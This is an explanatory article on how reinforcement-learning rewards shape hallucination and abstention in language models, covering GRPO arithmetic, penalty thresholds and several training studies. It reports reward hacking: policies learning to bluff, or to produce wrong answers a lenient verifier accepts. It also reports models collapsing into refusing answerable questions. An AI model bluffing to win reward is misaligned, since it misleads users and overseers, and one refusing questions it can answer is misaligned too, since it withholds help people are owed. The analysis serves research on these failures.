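# Uncertainty measures and hallucination penalties as rewards in language-model training

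## How reinforcement learning rewards guessing

A large language model is a program that continues text. Engineers build one in two stages. During pretraining, they train it on a very large body of writing to assign high probability to the words that come next. During post-training, they change how it answers people, and much of that work uses reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. When a question has a known answer, a correct response usually scores one point and any other response scores zero.

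A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. Some researchers instead count any statement that the training data or the prompt does not support, so hallucination rates from different studies are not always comparable. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available chat model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. An abstention, such as "I don't know", would have served the user better. When only correct answers earn credit, abstaining never scores better than guessing and almost always scores worse.

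### One update, step by step

The model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible answers, and an answer sampled from that distribution during training is called a rollout. A verifier decides whether the answer is right. The verifier may be a string comparison, a program that checks mathematical equivalence, or another language model. Each rollout receives a number called the reward, and training searches for the policy with the highest average reward over the prompts. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, define the standard reward for reasoning models, the binary correctness reward, as R = 1 if the output matches the reference answer and R = 0 if it does not.

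Many recent systems turn rewards into learning with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The procedure samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt, scores each one, and computes for rollout i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout then receives that advantage. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely under the policy, and a negative one makes them less likely. To limit how much a single step changes the policy, GRPO removes the incentive to push the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band around 1. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts and also penalised drift from a reference copy of the model.

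Suppose a prompt asks what year a town library opened, and the right answer is 1911. In a group of four responses, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 1908 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 1923 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| I don't know | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update makes "1911" more likely and pushes the other three rollouts down by the same amount, even though the fourth misled nobody. The update is the same whether the policy had good grounds for 1911 or guessed it by luck.

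Suppose the first rollout had been wrong too. All four rewards and their standard deviation would be 0, so the formula would give 0 divided by 0. Implementations deal with this in one of two ways. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to do mathematics with tools, adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage 0. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups that contain at least one correct and one incorrect answer. In both cases, the group's rewards have no effect on the policy. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a group of one abstention and one hallucination. A binary reward scores them equally, so the update favors neither.

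A binary reward never makes "I don't know" more likely. An abstention gets a negative advantage if any rollout in its group is correct, and an advantage of zero if none is.

Changing the reward values does not help. Wei and colleagues give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, but subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives exactly the same advantages as in the table above. A −1 discourages hallucination in particular only if abstentions do not also receive it.

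### A guess wins at any odds

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, and the policy's best guess on a question is right with probability p. Guessing then earns p on average, which is more than abstaining earns, however small p is. If the policy abstains with probability a, its expected reward is (1 − a)p, which rises at rate p as a falls. A smaller p slows this increase but never reverses it. On a hundred questions with p = 0.05, a policy that always guesses earns about 5 points and makes about 95 false statements, while one that always abstains earns 0 points.

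This slight advantage persists in practice when groups are large. If 64 independent rollouts each have a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96%, compared with 19% for a group of four. So most large groups contain a lucky answer for the update to reinforce.

Kalai and colleagues make the general observation that abstaining never has the highest expected score under a binary grader, whatever the test-taker believes about which response is right. A grader is binary if it gives every response 0 or 1 and every abstention 0, and the test-taker knows that the grading is binary but not which response is right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, gives a proof. Every grader the test-taker considers possible marks at least one response correct, so the probabilities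 that the individual responses are correct add up to at least 1. Since the list of plausible responses is finite, at least one has a probability above zero, and therefore a higher expected score than "I don't know".

The proof assumes that a correct response exists. If none does, p is 0 and guessing earns the same reward as abstaining. Training still doesn't discourage guessing in this case, because a policy that cannot tell unanswerable questions from hard ones loses no reward by guessing on both.

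### What Kalai and colleagues claim about evaluations

They criticise benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare finished models, but their account of hallucination starts with pretraining rather than reinforcement learning. They argue that fitting a model to text, even error-free text, produces false statements about facts that follow no pattern. In a simplified setting, the error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once, so if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training then removes many errors. They argue that the rest remain because developers use accuracy scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work, says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but that most of them encourage guessing.

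In support of this, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine use binary grading with no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies on a ten-point scale, and the rubric may still place an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors. They also tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model was given the questions once as written and once with an added instruction that only correct answers would earn credit.

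| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it makes nearly four times as many false statements. In the third row, GPT-5-mini was told to guess, and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points while its error rate rose by 55.9, or nearly ten new false answers for each new correct one. Guessing raised its score even though its guesses on the questions it had been leaving blank were evidently poor, with a p of about 0.1.

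A second experiment shows that a developer who judges models by accuracy alone would reject a method that reduces errors. Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. Errors fell for all four models, but so did accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, and from 37% to 34% for Claude Opus 4.5.

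### From the benchmark to the training run

The proof holds whether the grader is a benchmark or a training reward, so its conclusion also applies to the policy that training aims for. A reward's influence is, if anything, more direct, because it enters every update, while a benchmark affects a model only through the decisions of people who read its results. But the conclusion describes only the best policy under the reward and doesn't establish how fast training reaches it, or whether it does. For example, a policy that abstains on a question in every rollout never samples the lucky guess that would change its behaviour.

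Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from Meta, with GRPO and the binary reward, and counted any factually incorrect response as a hallucination. Across four question-answering benchmarks, with no documents to consult, the model was correct 32.1% of the time before this training, hallucinated 53.1% of the time, and abstained about 15% of the time. After training, it was correct 36.7% of the time and hallucinated 63.3% of the time. It no longer abstained, and its share of false answers rose more than its share of correct ones.

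When the model could read retrieved documents, training with a binary reward raised accuracy from 37.7% to 52.2% and reduced false answers from 54.1% to 47.7%, presumably because the documents contained information it could learn to use. A binary reward therefore doesn't always produce more false statements. In both settings, however, the model stopped abstaining almost entirely. With documents, its abstention rate fell from about 8% to nearly zero.

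The reward also affects what a model reports about its own reliability. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster, for whom it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If a model gets six of ten answers right at 90% confidence and five of ten right at 50%, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, and the ECE is 0.15.

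Damani and colleagues used the binary reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several passages. Accuracy there rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six datasets outside the training domain, accuracy hardly changed and the ECE worsened from 0.40 to 0.46. A model that gave every answer 100% confidence would have the same ECEs after training, 0.37 with 63.0% accuracy on HotpotQA and 0.46 with 53.9% accuracy on the other datasets. The trained model's confidence also separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. Training seems to have made the model more accurate on HotpotQA while leaving it nearly certain of almost every answer, which is unsurprising because the reward ignored confidence.

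Calibration error does not measure hallucination, however, as Kalai and colleagues show with two extreme cases. A model that gives only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, hallucinates constantly but has a perfect expected calibration error (ECE). If its answers were all right and its confidence were still 0%, it would never hallucinate but would have the worst possible ECE.

### Truth, the policy's confidence and the verifier's confidence

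Improving on the binary reward requires more information, and it matters which of three quantities that information measures. The first is whether the answer is true, which normally requires a reference answer or a source to check against. The second is the policy's confidence, which a designer can estimate from the model's stated confidence, its token probabilities, or the agreement between repeated rollouts. Much of the appeal of these estimates is that they don't require knowing the right answer. The third is the verifier's confidence in its own judgement.

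The policy is often more confident when its answer is true. In the birthday example, three attempts gave three dates, and the disagreement alone would have warned a reader not to trust them. Researchers call this kind of hallucination confabulation. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes it as giving arbitrary or mutually inconsistent answers when the question is repeated. But a model can also be consistently wrong, for instance when it reproduces errors and popular misconceptions from its training data. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although the correct answer is 1.

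If four rollouts all state the same popular misconception, the truth signal is 0 for each, but they agree perfectly, as they would on a fact that the model has learned well. A reward based only on agreement therefore gives the misconception the maximum score, however well agreement is measured. The binary correctness reward is no more useful here, because it scores all four rollouts equally and the group then has no effect on training.

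The verifier's confidence tends to get less attention, perhaps because most training code discards it. A verifier usually returns 0 or 1 whether the case was clear or borderline, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that current methods fully trust the reward signal. The same paper reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical solutions carefully checked by trained annotators. Kalai and colleagues cite findings that language-model judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. Such mistakes increase the reward for guessing. If a guess is correct with probability p and the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability f, guessing receives an average reward of p + (1 − p)f. With p = 0.05 and f = 0.1, the average is 0.145, and about two thirds of it comes from wrong answers.

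A policy can learn to produce whatever kind of wrong answer the verifier tends to pass. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Guessing under a binary reward is arguably a mild case, because the designer wanted the policy to know the answers, but rewarding correct answers also trained it to bluff.

### Why the theory of reward shaping gives no guarantee here

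Reward shaping means adding terms to a reward to steer learning. The practice is much older than language models, and it can teach unintended behaviour. In a 1998 case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the added reward and identified a form that avoids them. Their setting is a decision process in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, that gives each state a number, for instance its closeness to the goal. In the notation of the course notes *Inverse RL*, the added reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a is

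F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which the process discounts later rewards. With γ = 1 it is easy to see why this works. Each step pays the increase in potential, so a gain on the way towards the goal turns into an equal loss on the way back, and a closed loop earns exactly zero. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel and leave the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If the end of an episode has potential 0 by convention, the total is −Φ(first state), whatever the agent did in between. A constant that every course of action receives cannot change which one is best.

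The guarantee therefore holds for any choice of Φ. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* states that, without further assumptions about the decision process, adding any other kind of term may make a worse policy score highest. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without it that starts from suitably chosen estimates of how good each action is, so the shaping changes the learner's starting point but not its goal. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics nevertheless relied on simpler shaping terms that lack the guarantee.

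For a language model, the first state is the prompt, each token is an action, and the finished answer ends the episode. A potential-based term would add the same total to every rollout for a given prompt, and GRPO would remove it by subtracting the group mean. A penalty of 1 for false answers, added to the binary reward, is not potential-based because, for the same prompt, it lowers the reward for a wrong answer by 1 and leaves the reward for an abstention unchanged.

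Under the binary reward the best policy always guesses, so a term that left the best policy unchanged would not stop the guessing. Designers add hallucination penalties to make a different policy optimal, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover most of them. With the one-point penalty, a guess that is correct with probability p earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining is better whenever p is below one half. The three-valued reward of Wei and colleagues creates this incentive, while Kalai and colleagues choose the size of the penalty to set the break-even point at whatever level of confidence they want. Other terms have other break-even points, and some reward behaviour that their designers never considered, as the bicycle bonus did. Each term therefore requires a new calculation of which answer earns the most, given what the policy can know and what the verifier can check.

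## Penalties for wrong answers and rewards for abstaining

A one-point penalty for wrong answers puts the break-even point between guessing and abstaining at a 50% chance of being correct. Changing the rewards or penalties moves this point, and a designer can calculate it before training. Trained models follow it only loosely. In the experiments below, some kept guessing when their chance of being correct was far below it, while others stopped answering questions they had always got right.

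### Where the threshold falls

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns a, and a wrong answer costs c. An answer that is right with probability p then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)c = p(1 + c) − c.

Answering beats abstaining when this is larger than a, which happens when

p > (a + c) / (1 + c).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. Abstaining can be worthwhile even if its reward is negative, as long as the penalty is smaller than the one for a wrong answer.

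| Abstention earns (a) | Wrong answer costs (c) | Answer only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.65 |
| −0.25 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 9 | 0.90 |

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing the threshold first and deriving the penalty from it. A benchmark would state a confidence target t, give no points for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With a = 0 and c = t/(1 − t), the formula gives a threshold of t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9, though their 2025 text prints 2 as the penalty for 0.75, which would put the threshold at two thirds. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trace the same condition to a rule that Chow published in 1970 for deciding when to abstain.

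The formula's two settings, a and c, are equivalent to a single setting, because adding the same amount to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes neither the threshold nor the advantages that GRPO computes. With a = 0.3 and c = 1, for example, subtracting 0.3 from each reward and dividing by 0.7 gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1.86 for an error. A bonus of 0.3 for abstaining therefore has the same effect as raising the penalty from 1 to 1.86.

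The best achievable average reward is the larger of a and p(1 + c) − c. It changes continuously with p, but the best action switches abruptly at the threshold where the two are equal. With a = 0 and c = 1, guessing earns −0.02 when p is 0.49 and +0.02 when p is 0.51, so the best policy always abstains in the first case and always answers in the second. Mixing the two actions earns a weighted average of their rewards, so it never beats the better action. A policy that misjudges p slightly near the threshold loses very little reward, so training provides only a weak signal to correct it.

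### The threshold inside a group of rollouts

GRPO never sees p. It sees a handful of rollouts, and an abstention gains or loses probability depending on how the other rollouts did.

Wei and colleagues pay +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They call a group "pro-abstention" if it contains only abstentions and wrong answers, and "anti-abstention" if it contains an abstention and at least one correct answer, and they describe abstention as penalised in the latter. That is too broad. An abstention worth 0 has a positive advantage whenever the group's mean reward is negative, which is whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. Here are four groups of eight rollouts, each with two abstentions:

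| Correct | Wrong | Mean reward | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Advantage of an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −0.75 | none present | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 1 | 5 | −0.50 | +2.12 | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | +1.15 | −1.15 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | +0.25 | +0.90 | −1.51 | −0.30 |

By Wei and colleagues' definition, the group with one correct answer and five wrong ones is "anti-abstention", yet the update makes abstaining more likely. In general, the update favors abstaining when the share of correct answers among the rollouts that answered is below (a + c)/(1 + c). This is the same threshold as before, with that share in place of p. Wei and colleagues report that abstentions became rarer over training in their anti-abstention groups, which would make sense if correct answers usually outnumbered wrong ones there. A single success should not be enough to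 discourage abstaining, because training would then reinforce lucky guesses, as it does with the binary reward.

A small group can still push the policy towards abstaining when it should answer. If a question has p = 0.6 and seven of eight rollouts answer it, wrong answers outnumber correct ones 29% of the time, and those groups favour abstaining. Over many groups this noise averages out, but the point where the pushes towards answering and abstaining balance depends on how the advantage is scaled. Bottman and Oblomkov show that this point is exactly the threshold if the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives more weight to groups whose rewards are close together. This moves the balance point by an amount that depends on the group size and on how success rates vary between questions.

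### What the three-valued reward achieved

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark that comes with web pages for each question. They tested the models on CRAG and three benchmarks not used in training: NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which requires several steps of reasoning per question. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, compared the answers with reference answers. The main measure, the truthfulness score, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones.

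They compared the reward with seven alternatives:

- prompting the model without further training
- supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce the reference answers
- rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which trains it on its own successful reasoning, and on reasoning that ends in "I don't know" for questions it cannot answer
- R-Tuning, which replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" on such questions
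- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)
- reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), an earlier method for teaching refusal
- the binary reward

These are the averages over the four benchmarks for the Llama model, in percent:

| Method | Correct, no documents | False | Score | Correct, with documents | False | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 32.1 | 53.1 | −20.9 | 37.7 | 54.1 | −16.4 |
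| SFT | 24.8 | 75.2 | −50.3 | 41.1 | 58.9 | −17.8 |
| RFT | 31.7 | 56.8 | −25.1 | 37.7 | 53.5 | −15.8 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | −13.6 | 40.1 | 48.8 | −8.7 |
| RLHF | 20.7 | 57.8 | −37.1 | 42.9 | 49.6 | −6.6 |
| RLKF | 24.9 | 34.7 | −9.8 | 37.0 | 35.4 | 1.6 |
| Binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | −26.7 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 4.5 |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 10.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 25.6 |

Most of these methods scored below 0, the score a model would get by abstaining on everything. The three-valued reward had by far the fewest false answers in both settings, but its accuracy was lower than the binary reward's, by 7.8 points with documents and 5.7 without. For Qwen the drop was about 10 points in both settings, which left accuracy slightly below that of the untrained model.

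With documents, the Llama model trained on the three-valued reward gave 7.8 points fewer correct answers and 28.9 points fewer false ones than the Llama model trained on the binary reward, so an estimated 21% of the answers it gave up would have been right. The same calculation gives between 12% and 22% for the other three comparisons. The models therefore gave up mostly poor guesses, well below the threshold of 0.5. Even with the three-valued reward, Llama didn't abstain often enough on MuSiQue. Without documents, it got 8.2% of those questions right and 16.0% wrong, so only about a third of the answers it gave were correct.

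On CRAG alone, with documents provided, training with the three-valued reward cut false answers from the prompted model's 43.5% to 19.4% and raised accuracy from 48.8% to 56.6%. The binary reward raised accuracy further, to 60.3%. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time and answered the rest falsely, while the SFT model and the model trained with the binary reward gave false answers to nearly all of them. The reduction in false answers on CRAG was smaller for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a larger model that gave fewer false answers to begin with. Its rate fell from 27.1% to 18.2%.

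The truthfulness score is the average of the three-valued reward, multiplied by 100, so the comparison favours the model trained on that reward. Wei and colleagues checked this by scoring abstentions as plus or minus half a point, and their model still scored higher than the prompting and fine-tuning baselines on CRAG in both cases. Two other judge models gave similar results, rating between 18.2% and 20.2% of answers false.

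### Changing what an abstention earns

Their test of the abstention reward, on CRAG with documents, shows the threshold at work:

| Abstention earns | Threshold | Correct | False | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 removed 6.1 points of correct answers and 3.6 points of false ones, so about 63% of the removed answers would have been right. This matches the formula, which predicts that the change should affect answers with p between 0.50 and 0.75. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 was clearly worthwhile, since only 13% of the removed answers were right, a lower share than the formula predicts.

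Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best training reward for abstaining. But their evaluation score also gives an abstention 0 points, so it is not surprising that the model trained with that reward did best. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would lead by 51.6 to 49.2.

They also tried a variant in which the reward depends on whether the model could answer the question. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and labelled the question "out-of-knowledge" if none was correct. Abstaining on a labelled question earns +1 and any other response earns −1, while unlabelled questions keep the usual rewards.

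The label is unreliable for questions that the model very rarely gets right. If each sample has a 0.3% chance of being correct, the chance that all 256 fail is 0.997^256, or about 0.46. Abstaining on that question therefore earns +1 or 0 with nearly equal probability, or +1 or −1 if the variant starts from the binary reward. A question with a 1% success rate doesn't receive the label 92% of the time, even though a model should abstain on it under any threshold in the tables above.

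Adding the label to the binary reward reduced the average share of false answers over the four benchmarks, with documents, from 47.7% to 38.3% and raised the score from 4.5 to 11.7. Adding it to the three-valued reward left false answers at about 19% and lowered the score from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the label staying fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training.

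GRPO's normalisation may be another reason. In a group of two abstentions and six wrong answers, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 whether an abstention earns 0 or +1, because normalisation removes the difference. On a labelled question, the variant therefore changes the update only if some rollout is correct, and then it penalises that rollout as if it were wrong. With the binary reward, the label is useful because without it a group of abstentions and wrong answers produces no update.

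### When the model stops answering

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the abstention reward over a similar range and got a much more abrupt result. They used GRPO with groups of eight to train two small open models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, on medical entrance-exam questions from MedMCQA. They added "I don't know" to each question's four options. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1.

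| Abstention earns | Threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 44.8% / 48.6% / 6.6% | 65.4% / 27.3% / 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

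At −0.5 the threshold is 0.25, the success rate of a blind guess among four options, and neither model abstained. Before training, Granite was right on about 48% of the questions it answered. Once the threshold rose above that, Granite abstained on most questions and, as it rose further, on all of them. Qwen's initial accuracy was about 71%, above every threshold in the table, and it always kept answering at least some questions.

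Jha and colleagues conclude that abstention rewards between about −0.25 and 0.3 reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy. Granite's results at 0 and 0.3 do not support that. For Qwen, only a reward of 0.3 clearly reduced errors compared with the untrained model, and it removed about as many correct answers as wrong ones. The test set had only around 100 questions, so a percentage near 50 has a standard error of about 5 points. The smaller differences could therefore be due to chance, but Granite's collapse is far too large for that.

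If Granite had applied the threshold to each question separately, it would have kept answering the questions it knew well. Bottman and Oblomkov directly tested whether a model does this, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The model was right on 70.1% of the answers it gave to a sample of training problems, so they calculated that answering would break even on average at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They then trained it for 100 steps with penalties above and below that value.

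With a quarter of the break-even penalty, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of held-out problems, about as often as before training. With four times the penalty, it abstained on at least 99% of them in both runs. These included every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training, where an answer would almost certainly have earned a point.

Some of this follows from the size of the rewards. In their analysis, where the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, a group of n rollouts pushes towards answering by an expected amount

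(n − 1) h (1 − h) [p(1 + c) − c − a],

where h is the probability that the policy answers rather than abstains. At four times the break-even penalty, c is 9.36. The bracket is +1 for a problem the model always solves and −2.1 for one it solves 70% of the time, so the harder problem pushes towards silence twice as hard as the easy one pushes back. The pushes do not stay with their own problems, either. "I don't know" is the same phrase whatever the question, and an update that makes it more likely on one problem can make it more likely on others.

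The factor h(1 − h) helps explain why a model that rarely answers may not recover. It is 0.25 when the policy answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so training can do less to restore answers as they become rarer. If every rollout in every group abstains, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

Spillover also occurs in the other direction. Below the break-even penalty, the model still answered most of the problems on which it should have abstained, judging by its own success rate. At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, it kept answering 94% of the held-out problems. Answering at that penalty is worthwhile only when accuracy exceeds 0.75, and the model's accuracy rose from 0.70 to above that threshold within 40 steps. The model was somewhat sensitive to the individual problem in this run, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had originally solved at most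 five times out of eight and on 1% of the rest.

Bottman and Oblomkov propose training first with a reward that favours attempts, then making it stricter once the model's success rate exceeds the stricter reward's threshold. They tested this on logic problems in which the model could receive a fixed reward for an unproved claim or risk a proof that a program would check. The safe option was a bluff instead of an abstention, but the trade-off is the same. Models trained at the strict setting from the start attempted a proof on 20% to 47% of the relevant problems after 160 steps. Models first trained on a reward for valid proofs alone ended at 78% to 82%. Bottman and Oblomkov did not try the equivalent for abstention, which would be to start with a small penalty for errors and raise it as accuracy improves.

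Supervised training can also produce blanket refusal. Wei and colleagues tested an R-Tuning model that had learned to say "I don't know" on CRAG questions, and it abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K math problems and solved 2.4%. Before training, the model had solved 83.0%. The model trained on the three-valued reward solved 84.6% and abstained on only 2.7%.

### When the model never tries abstaining

Reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the model samples. Jha and colleagues found this to be a problem on MATH, a set of competition problems with open-ended answers. Before training, Granite abstained on 0.03% of the problems, even with a prompt to answer only if certain. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight responses contains an abstention, so the abstention reward rarely applies. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, accuracy had risen from 46% to 66%, but the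 model answered the other 34% incorrectly and never abstained.

As a remedy, they added a supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning, training the model on MedMCQA answers, 30% of which they had replaced at random with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning on MATH with an abstention reward of −0.5, this model got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. They say this halved the errors and lowered accuracy by about 10 points, which is roughly true relative to the untrained model. Compared with the model that skipped the warm-up, it got 31 points fewer right and only 8 points fewer wrong. That was a very bad tradeoff, because abstaining earns less than a correct answer under any of these rewards.

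Random replacement is probably part of the cause, since it teaches the model to abstain regardless of what it knows. Yet replacing only the answers to questions the model got wrong did worse on MATH, with 21.3% right, 33.7% wrong and 44.4% abstentions. Jha and colleagues point out that about 60% of this model's answers were "I don't know" after the warm-up, and suggest that reinforcement learning could not correct this. They recommend keeping the share of "I don't know" examples to 20% or 30%.

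### Training on questions with no answer

Another way to reward abstention is to include questions for which it is the correct response. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) first measured how ordinary training on mathematics affects refusal. They rewarded four open models for correct answers to competition problems, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. All four became less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. On a set of human-written unanswerable word problems, for example, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%.

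They then used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite competition problems so that they had no answer, for instance by deleting a necessary number or making a condition contradictory. A refusal earned a reward of 1 on these problems and 0 on ordinary ones, where only a correct answer earned 1. Replacing 10% of the training data with these unanswerable problems raised the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 85% on the human-written problems and to 99% on SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions. The rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from nearly zero to 79% and 70%. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, hardly changed when 10% of the data was replaced and needed 30% to learn to refuse.

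Accuracy on ordinary mathematics usually fell by 5 points or less. The largest losses came on AMC 23, a set of 40 competition problems, where the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points. When half the data was unanswerable, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

A loss of accuracy like this is to be expected from the reward itself. Suppose a problem has probability u of being unanswerable, given what the policy can detect, and the policy would solve it with probability q if it were answerable. Refusing earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)q, so refusing is better when q is below u/(1 − u). If the policy cannot distinguish the two kinds of problem, u is the share of unanswerable problems in the training mix. The cut-off for q is then 0.11 at a 10% share, 0.43 at 30% and 1 at 50%, so at 50% the policy should refuse every problem it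 is not certain to solve. The actual models kept most of their accuracy, so they evidently could distinguish many of the problems, but the mixing ratio sets the cut-off for the rest.

The labels also introduce some error. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the problems rewritten by o3-mini, and about 13% failed the review. When a failed rewrite still has an answer, training rewards the policy for refusing to answer it.

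Song and colleagues take the results on SelfAware as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge rather than just surface features of mathematics problems. The experiment does not establish this, because all five of their answerable test sets contain mathematics or physics problems. A model that refused every factual question would have scored 100% on SelfAware without lowering its scores on the other test sets. Interpreting the 99% refusal rate requires also testing the models on factual questions that have answers.

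### What the verifier counts as an abstention

With three possible rewards, the verifier must identify abstentions as well as correct answers, and errors in identifying either can change what the policy learns.

A verifier that rejects correct answers can push a model into abstaining on almost every question. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model verifier with a rule-based one, the policy answered 3.6% of CRAG questions incorrectly and practically none correctly, and abstained on the rest. In one of their examples, the model was asked how many times the singer Lizzo had won the Grammy for Album of the Year, and it answered 0. The reference was a sentence stating that she had never won it. A language model can recognize that the two answers agree even though the strings don't match.

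If the verifier accepts only half of all correct answers, an answer with p = 0.9 is rewarded 45% of the time, and with a penalty of 1 the policy does better to abstain. Answering never earns more than abstaining on average, however easy the question. Under the binary reward, the same verifier would slow learning but would not make abstaining the best choice.

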